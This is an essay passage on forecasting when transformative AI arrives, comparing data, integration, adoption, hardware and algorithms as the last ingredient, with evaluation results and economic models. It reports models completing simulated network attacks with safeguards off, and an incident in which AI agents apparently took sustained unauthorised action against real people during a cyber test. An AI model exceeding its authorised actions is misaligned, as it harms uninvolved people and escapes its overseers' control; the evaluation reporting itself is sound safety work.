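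Progress after 2012 also counts against giving data all the credit. The contest kept using the same kind of images, but the winning error rate fell below 3% by 2017. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which analyses about a hundred image-recognition models, estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months.

ImageNet had been public for three years before AlexNet, so there was an early sign of the advance. But most experts in image recognition thought neural networks were unpromising and saw ImageNet mainly as a harder test for their existing methods. The dataset was a useful warning only to people who already thought neural networks were promising.

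AlphaFold's data had been accumulating for much longer. Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures, in 1971 with seven entries. Each entry could take months or years of laboratory work. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in 2020, the archive held about 170,000. The program learned to predict a protein's structure from its sequence of building blocks and related sequences from other species. In that year's round of a long-running prediction contest, its median score was 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of many laboratory measurements.

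Anyone could have counted the archive's entries each year, but the count would not have predicted AlphaFold 2's success in 2020. The data was necessary, but the last ingredient was probably the algorithm, since AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, as the transformer does. DeepMind also supplemented the data by training the program on some of its own predictions. The contest gave better warning, because an earlier and much weaker AlphaFold had won it in 2018. Slow data collection helps people forecast a date only if an algorithm that can use the data already exists.

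Sometimes researchers have the data and don't realise they need it. The computer scientist Alexei Efros gives face detection as an example in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. Around 2001, three different algorithms learned to find faces about equally well. Efros thinks the breakthrough came from also training them on pictures without faces, which had always been easy to get.

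### From dataset to breakthrough

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that data had limited AI more often than algorithms had. For six well-known advances, he counted how many years earlier researchers had proposed the main algorithm and how many years earlier the main dataset had become available.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
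|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

If this pattern were reliable, a government that saw an important new dataset could expect a breakthrough within about three years. But six successes can't show how often a new dataset leads to nothing, and Wissner-Gross chose the cases himself.

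He also dated the two columns differently. For algorithms he went back to an early ancestor, and for data he often used the latest edition. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm to the general type of network, which was 25 years old, although the specific design was new in 2014. He dated Watson's data to an update of Wikipedia and other sources a year before it won, although Wikipedia was then ten years old. For AlphaFold 2, the dating method determines whether the data or the algorithm came last. Its dataset was 49 years old if dated from the archive's founding but almost new if dated from the latest entries, while attention-based models of its general kind were about three years old.

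The comparison leaves out hardware. Deep Blue's specially built chips examined about 200 million chess positions a second, which probably mattered more than its collection of grandmaster games. The computers in the other cases were mostly recent too, so the same reasoning would make hardware look like the last ingredient.

A short delay between a dataset and a breakthrough can even mean that the data was easy to get. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its breakthrough, perhaps because the company was ready to use it. If developers can collect data within months of wanting it, a lack of data will rarely delay them for long.

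Wissner-Gross suggested in 2016 that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standard examinations within a few years. Language models were passing them by 2023, and web text was essential to those models. But they also relied on the transformer, introduced in 2017, and on far more hardware than anyone had used in 2016.

### Robots in late 2026

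Robotics is the best place to look for a data shortage now. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models benefit from internet-scale text, but robots have no comparable record of physical experience.

A rough calculation shows how slowly robot data might accumulate. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, so 300 trillion tokens would be 10 trillion seconds of footage. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would need almost 50 years to record that much. If the fleet doubled every year, it would need five to six years. People could track the data's growth by counting robots, and would probably see the robots improve as the data came in. But nobody knows whether robots need nearly as much data as language models did.

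On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced its newest model for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) says that, compared with the earlier model, success rates rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

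The model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get twenty in a row right only 44% of the time. More physical data may explain the gains, but so could new training methods.

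Language models not built specifically for robots offer a better test. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had such models write code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts in different rooms, then faced ten new rooms with only the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

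The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got a piece of laundry into the washing machine. Cloth and dishes are hard to grip, and knowing what they are for doesn't help much. This looks like a lack of physical experience, but the robot's hands, its sensors or the simulation itself could also be the cause.

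Other results suggest that robots can manage with little new data. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a smaller robot model could adapt to a new two-armed machine in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an earlier simulated test in which general models followed instructions better than specialised robot models but handled objects worse. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it properly after the researchers told it in one sentence to hold the handles.

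The speed of recent progress is also evidence against a long wait for robot fleets. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that sells robot evaluations, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best system's odds of outscoring a fixed older model grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in three months. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for about a fivefold gain within eight days. Dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend. But on the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model still finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115.

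Playground suspects that developers have been training their language models specially for robots. Astra's odds were about nine times better than its programming scores would predict. If Playground is right, data may well have been the limit, and developers found enough of it, real or simulated, to make a large difference within months. If it is wrong, the improvement came from more general abilities, and physical data mattered less than people thought. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the robot data and one without, and publish the results.

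Counting robots would have given poor warning of the autumn's jump, because a new language model can run on machines that companies have already installed, so their abilities could change with a software update. A shortage of data on physical tasks also may not delay transformative AI at all, if AI that only works on computers can change the economy enough while people continue to do those tasks.

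## The case that integration will be last

A developer could have enough chips, a good algorithm and plenty of data, and still need to give the model a memory, connect it to tools, keep it working for days and perhaps get many copies to cooperate. Either this technical integration or adoption by organisations could come last, but technical integration could give less warning. A model that has never finished a certain job may finish it nearly every time a few months later, whereas organisations usually take years to change, and outsiders can watch the change happen.

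### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing the job is p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 100 steps | Average mistakes per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

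An evaluator who tests single steps would see a modest improvement, from 95% to 99.5%, while the AI went from almost always failing to finish a customer's job to usually finishing it.

The chance of finishing a long job rises steeply as per-step reliability improves, but the rise still takes time. Going from a 10% chance of finishing to a 90% chance requires cutting the per-step error rate about 22-fold, however long the job is. If developers halve the error rate every six months, that takes a little over two years. Evaluators who count only finished jobs will miss much of the early improvement. If they run a 100-step job ten times, their chance of seeing at least one success is 6% when the system is 95% reliable per step, and 99% when it is 99% reliable.

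Engineers may be able to cut the error rate much faster by improving the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let a model act on its own, than by retraining the model. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, and a new checking tool catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only 0.5% of steps then stay wrong, so the chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%. A few engineers might write such a tool in weeks, and they would not need a new data centre that outsiders could notice. The ability that the model already had, but could not use without the tool, would have been an overhang.

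Two things make this less likely. Models are often bad at spotting their own mistakes, so a checker that repairs 90% of them may be hard to build. Many engineers are also already working on scaffolds and have probably found most of the easy gains.

When a large project succeeds, outsiders can find it hard to tell why. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. Google also did not release the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many simple operating systems that students have put online. Kapoor and Narayanan still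 counted the project as further evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, but they could not tell whether the scaffold would work as well on a different job.

### From never to always

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has recorded models going from never completing a whole task to always completing it. The first sign of this change came in April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average, six fewer than Mythos Preview, and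 never finished.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two later models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

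The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result does not show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company.

Multiplying many small improvements probably can't explain the whole jump. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 10% chance of success and GPT-6 Astra a 90% chance, the error rate per step would have had to fall about 22-fold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, compares the same two models on tests that give a range of scores. On a set of attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. If those scenarios also depended on long chains of steps, the error rate per step would have had to fall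 only 2.5-fold. On Irregular's hard challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the hardest category.

The newer model may have become much better at recovering from mistakes, which would raise its success on long tasks more than on short ones. Or it may have gained a single ability needed to complete Zero Energy. In the second case, even careful measurement of the other steps would have given little idea of when the whole task would become possible.

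People who followed the field knew that AI was quickly getting better at hacking. In February the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at the February rate task length would double in that time. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, said the staff had expected the test to go unsolved for much longer, but the models solved it the first time they tried.

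The public also heard about the result later than the government did. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model, and the institute published its findings about two weeks later, on 1 December. The public therefore had no advance warning of this ability, although the public version had safeguards that the tested one did not.

### Why adoption might take decades

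Even a system that can do a whole job does nothing for an organisation that isn't using it. Kapoor and Narayanan have made the best-known case that the time organisations take to adopt AI will slow its economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk to a World Bank conference, Narayanan said he expected AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well.

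They divide the path from a better model to a changed economy into four stages. Developers improve the model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model mostly speeds up the first. The last stage is the least predictable because many people have to agree. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

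Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI often speeds up work that wasn't causing the delay. Earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains, and the remaining obstacles tend to be regulations or other outside constraints. In law and science, competition can also offset the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

AI as Normal Technology also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. It reports that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes. Only 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the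 year before.

Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology and measure use of much weaker models. But the economy had still not changed much by the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Thompson accepted their argument that AI's economic effects would be slow, but not their views on safety.

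*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that effects which start gradually may not stay gradual. One would expect a slow start if AI spreads like electricity, but also if it still lacks the last few abilities it needs to do whole jobs and people are waiting for those before reorganising their work.

### The least automated task

Economists have formalized the argument that the slowest part holds back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential. How much a scarce task limits output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even with an unlimited amount of most tasks.

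The mathematics is simplest when σ is one half. With two tasks producing amounts Y₁ and Y₂, total output Y is given by

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

If each task produces 2, total output is 1. If AI then makes the first task unlimited, 1/Y₁ becomes zero and total output rises to 2. It can't go any higher until somebody improves the second task. More generally, if AI performs without limit a set of tasks that accounts for a share s of current spending, output is multiplied by

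(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all thinking work people could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at about a third.

| σ | Output gain from unlimited software | Output gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The main simulations use a σ of 0.3, based on a reading of historical data. With that value, unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of all tasks without limit, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%, which might include rewiring old buildings or looking after a confused patient at night.

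Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up the research that leads to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in American business generally, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% a year by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people, because explosive growth requires every essential task to be automated.

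This makes economic statistics a poor source of early warning. In the slower simulation, the path with full automation looks the same for about 75 years as the path on which people always have to do 3% of the tasks. Full automation eventually leads to explosive growth, while the other path leads to very slow growth. An official could not tell from income figures during that time which path the economy was on. For the same reason, the ordinary growth and unemployment figures of 2026 are weak evidence that AI will stay an ordinary technology.

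The dates are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Both of their scenarios rely on past rates of machine improvement, including for machines nothing like today's AI. The elasticity also matters a great deal, since raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 14% to 238%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks disagreement over how much these bottlenecks matter explains most of the difference between economists' and AI researchers' views.

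### Whether the first adequate system will be far better than people

A language model that gained its one missing ability would already exceed people in many others. AI Impacts discusses a more general form of this argument, called "uneven skills", in which the first machine adequate at every part of a job is far better than people at most parts. For example, the first self-driving car safe enough to drive anywhere may already be far better than people at noticing bicycles. If such cars quickly became common, cyclists would suddenly be much safer.

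AI Impacts doesn't find this convincing. If the argument were right, large jumps should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are fairly common and large jumps are rare. People can also start using parts of a new process before it completely replaces the old one. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation.

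The last column of the table on the 100-step job shows how such help can make a jump more gradual. Suppose a person watches the AI and fixes its mistakes. At 95% reliability, the person has to fix five steps per job, at 99% one step, and at 99.5% one step in every two jobs. The person's workload falls tenfold, a much smaller change than the hundredfold rise in jobs that the AI can finish alone.

AI Impacts also gives an economic reason to expect smooth progress. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed a certain speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be extremely expensive. Similarly, if an AI that could do a whole job were very valuable, developers would pay a lot to build an early version, and the first one might be no cheaper than a human worker.

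The counterargument has limits, some of which AI Impacts recognises. A person can supply judgement that a machine lacks, but a human driver can't use the speed of a machine that thinks quickly but can't drive safely. The person helping also needs the right skills. An expert hacker could already have used an unreliable AI by correcting its mistakes, so a more reliable model is a gradual improvement. Someone without those skills would have got nothing from the earlier model but might get a complete attack from the later one.

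The prices on Zero Energy don't fit well with an expensive first version either. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to succeed, took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. At $100 an hour, $429 would pay a human specialist for about four hours. These prices exclude the cost of training the model, which developers spread over many other uses. A general-purpose model can therefore cross a threshold in one field without anyone spending much money specifically to cross it.

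### AI that does its own integration work

If adoption is slow because it takes a lot of skilled work, AI might do that work itself. Developers already employ people to help customers adopt AI. OpenAI's engineers, for example, have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers to fit AI into decisions about pesticides. A capable AI could do much the same for thousands of companies at once, connecting their software, rewriting their procedures and teaching their staff.

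How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a new system, with six for technical work and training and four for regulatory approval and agreements about who is liable for mistakes. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, adoption would take 4.6 years. Even faster AI couldn't get it below four years unless it also helped the regulators or persuaded them to ask for less. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about AI that improves itself. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, and should stay there, so improving its design can't remove them.

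New companies might avoid some of these limits. A company built around AI from the start has no old departments to reorganise, and could take customers from companies that have them. That would be harder in hospitals, where the law limits who may do the work, than in advertising or software.

AI developers probably face the lowest barriers to adopting AI. They know the technology, already store much of their work on computers and need few permits to run experiments. If AI speeds up their research, its abilities could grow quickly while the rest of the economy barely changes. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to produce superintelligence, because they think outside bottlenecks limit how fast powerful AI can be built as well as how it is used. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

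The amount of warning depends largely on what developers can learn without leaving the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind the slow view, asks in its subtitle what would follow if general AI can't come out of an ivory tower. If an AI can learn to run a company only by running companies, it has to be in fairly wide use before it becomes very capable. Slow adoption would then slow the growth of its abilities too, and people would see weaker versions first. If simulations and tests inside a laboratory are enough, slow adoption elsewhere would neither delay those abilities nor ensure that people see weaker versions first.

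### Dangers that need no adoption

A criminal can start using a new AI right away, while a bank may need years of meetings before it lets one approve loans. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. So dangers could arrive quickly even if their prediction of slow economic change is right.

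The bottleneck models can even make the dangers look worse. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that if every link in a chain is essential, an AI that is superhuman at only one thing adds little to output but can do great harm by breaking one link. For example, somebody could use an AI that is extremely good at programming to attack the financial system.

Some dangers may arise even without an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an incident in 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The agents were being evaluated to find out how dangerous such models are, and had not been deployed in the economy.

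Suppose all the technical parts of transformative AI are ready in 2034, but organisations take until 2055 to reorganise around it. By the definition used here, transformative AI arrives in 2055. That gives anyone worried about jobs 21 years of warning, but those worried about attacks, or about a developer losing control of its own system, have to prepare for 2034.

Slow adoption also makes defence harder, because most defences work only once organisations adopt them. After the April test, the institute recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough record-keeping, which many organisations still lack. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

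They may have only months before similar abilities are available without a developer's safeguards. In a comparison from the summer of 2026, the institute found that the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, an organisation that needs two years from the model's release to replace its old systems will finish at least 17 months after attackers can download a comparable model.

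## Whether plenty of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of another

Developers rarely leave a surplus of one ingredient idle while they wait for another. They can substitute, using more of one ingredient to make up for too little of another. If they run short of text, they can train a larger model on the text they have. If a model lacks a skill, a person can supply it, and a clumsy algorithm may still work with enough chips. Substitution uses up part of an overhang before the last ingredient arrives, so AI is already better by then and the jump in its abilities is smaller.

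Most disagreements about sudden arrivals depend on how far one ingredient can substitute for another. Bostrom and Byrnes both describe a missing idea that changes everything within a short time. That can happen only if chips, data and human help could do little to make up for the missing idea beforehand. The formula for the arrival date, T = max(H, A, D, I), rests on the same assumption, since having more than enough of one ingredient doesn't make the date any earlier.

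### A formula for substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti applied to tasks, works for ingredients too. Economists put it into a constant-elasticity production function. With two equally weighted inputs, X and Z, output Y is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more chips per researcher, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is zero, output depends only on the scarcer input, as with left and right shoes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(XZ).

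Suppose a developer's hardware is at 100 and the quality of its algorithms rises from 1 to 100. Output ends at 100 however easily one can substitute for the other, so the size of the jump depends on how much the developer could already do with plentiful hardware and poor algorithms.

| Elasticity | Output before | Output after | Jump | Years of progress, if output had been tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
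| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 100 | 100-fold | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 50-fold | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 3.3-fold | 1.1 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 100 | 2-fold | 0.6 |

Substitution also makes transformative AI arrive earlier. If transformative AI needs an output of 30, a developer with an elasticity of 2 reaches that output before the algorithms improve at all. At an elasticity of 1, the algorithms have to reach 9, and with no substitution they have to reach 30.

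If the elasticity of substitution between hardware and the other ingredients is below 1, extra hardware helps only up to a limit, as with Jones and Tonetti's automated tasks. If it is above 1, there is no such limit, and a developer with enough money can make up for any shortage by buying more hardware.

Even with no substitution, output rises only as fast as the late input does. If hardware comes last and the stock of chips triples each year, output also triples each year, which is fast but not a discontinuity, and a hundredfold rise takes 4.2 years. If the late input is an idea that one laboratory can program in a month, the hundredfold rise can happen within that month. An elasticity of substitution of 2 would reduce the gain to 3.3-fold, which could still surprise people. A low elasticity is therefore most worrying when the late input is an idea or a trick for using existing data, and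 less worrying when it requires new factories or power stations.

### How much a better algorithm depends on hardware

Calculations of effective compute usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain.

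Researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. Some of them evidently did the same job, because the combined gain over an older type of network was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard language networks before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated the curves to the typical training run of 2023, about 10²² operations, where switching from LSTMs to early transformers would have given a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better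 balance between model size and amount of text added another 3.7-fold gain. These two changes make up 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. For a small run of 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress since 2012 might come to only about 20-fold.

The extrapolation is long, since none of the test models had more than 30 million weights, and the results are sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM curve. The experiments also leave out better data, reasoning and reinforcement learning. Still, if the pattern is roughly right, hardware and algorithms are less interchangeable than the usual calculation implies, and a new algorithm may help far more when chips are plentiful.

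If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023 but hardware had grown as it did, the first company to switch would have gained 352-fold at once. That equals about four years of growth in training compute at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. In reality, developers got part of that gain in 2017 and the rest gradually, as they built larger models. An algorithm invented late can therefore cause a bigger jump than it would have caused earlier. It may also come with less warning, because a researcher who tried it on a very small model would see a gain of less than tenfold and might not think it worth scaling up.

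Slower hardware growth could also slow measured progress in algorithms, because some of the threefold annual improvement that forecasters attribute to algorithms may come from applying old ideas at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same extra efficiency trick. Their efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, even though nobody invents anything new during the series and they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

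### What it takes to find an algorithm

An algorithm that helps only on large computers may still take little computing to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original researchers had used in their published experiments on each. He then asked how many would have been possible under a legal limit on computing.

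About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a full model. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which is within both limits. The transformer alone accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, so counting innovations understates how much progress would have been possible under these limits.

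These figures give some support to Byrnes's claim that a new paradigm would need little computing, at least for its discovery. But they cover only published successes. A team that could test the right idea on eight chips might need thousands to find it, because it would also have to test the wrong ones. Barnett could not count failed experiments, earlier work the papers relied on, or later tests at larger scales, and he had no data on the leading companies' secret methods.

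The computing behind innovations that needed a substantial amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If that growth continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s. Researchers may be using more chips only because they have them, but if they need them, it is becoming harder for better ideas to make up for a shortage of hardware.

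### Chess on old computers

Chess is a good place to measure how far better software can make up for weaker hardware, because programs can play each other on any machine and be rated on the results. IBM's Deep Blue needed its special chips to beat the world champion in 1997. In 2020 hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated that the much newer program Stockfish 8 would have reached Deep Blue's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994.

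Three years before Deep Blue won, desktop computers were already powerful enough to run a world-class chess program, and only the algorithm was missing. IBM made up for a worse algorithm with far more computing instead of waiting for a better one. This substitution used up most of the hardware overhang, and chess programs improved fairly steadily instead of jumping when better software arrived.

Other kinds of AI may be less able than chess programs to make up for a shortage of one ingredient with plenty of another. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves, so almost any extra computing makes them play better. hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow machines than traditional ones did, which fits the finding that transformers do best at large scale.

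Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cites an earlier survey of several fields by Katja Grace, who found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to performance as better hardware. He adds that the two contributions are hard to separate, because faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. If AI takes over the research, someone has to estimate how much of the progress in algorithms came from experiments and how much from thinking.

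### Rapid progress on fixed hardware

AI that can do AI research would make research labour abundant very quickly, while the supply of chips would take years to grow. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the extent to which more and better thinking can replace computing power. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware.

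The argument starts from the large number of copies of an AI a training cluster can run. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months with human researchers, and that millions of automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. Progress after that depends on whether each doubling makes the next one quicker.

Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas doubles its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. Progress slows down if the next doubling takes six papers, because the two AIs need three months to write them, but speeds up if it takes three, because they need only a month and a half. If each doubling keeps taking 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, efficiency in this model becomes infinite after eight months, though real software would hit a limit before then.

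Forethought summarises this with a number r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Ignoring the loss from having many researchers duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer, so if the first took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year and then slow down. At r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, and the whole series would be over in under three months. The threshold is r = 1.

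Past research gives estimates on both sides of the threshold. The central figures are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raised its guess for AI to between 1 and 4 because these studies mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because all the studies come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year.

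That last correction may be too small. When Forethought published its argument in March 2025, it suggested checking whether growing hardware had made advances such as the transformer possible. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing hardware produced much of the measured benefit of these advances. On fixed hardware, AI researchers could still invent new algorithms, but they could no longer gain more from old ones by using them at a larger scale.

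### The compute bottleneck

Sceptics object that automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Epoch AI formalised this objection using the production function, with research labour and computing as the two inputs. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If the elasticity between research labour and computing is similar, even unlimited labour can speed up AI research only by a limited amount without more computing.

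With equal weights, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's speed.

| Elasticity between research labour and computing | Greatest possible speed-up on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.71 allows a modest acceleration and one of 0.91 allows an enormous one, although the difference between them is small by the standards of economic measurement. The ceiling also depends on how scarce labour is today. At an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is 5 with equal weights, 25 if labour has three quarters of the weight, and 2 if it has one quarter. Nobody outside the companies has good data on these weights.

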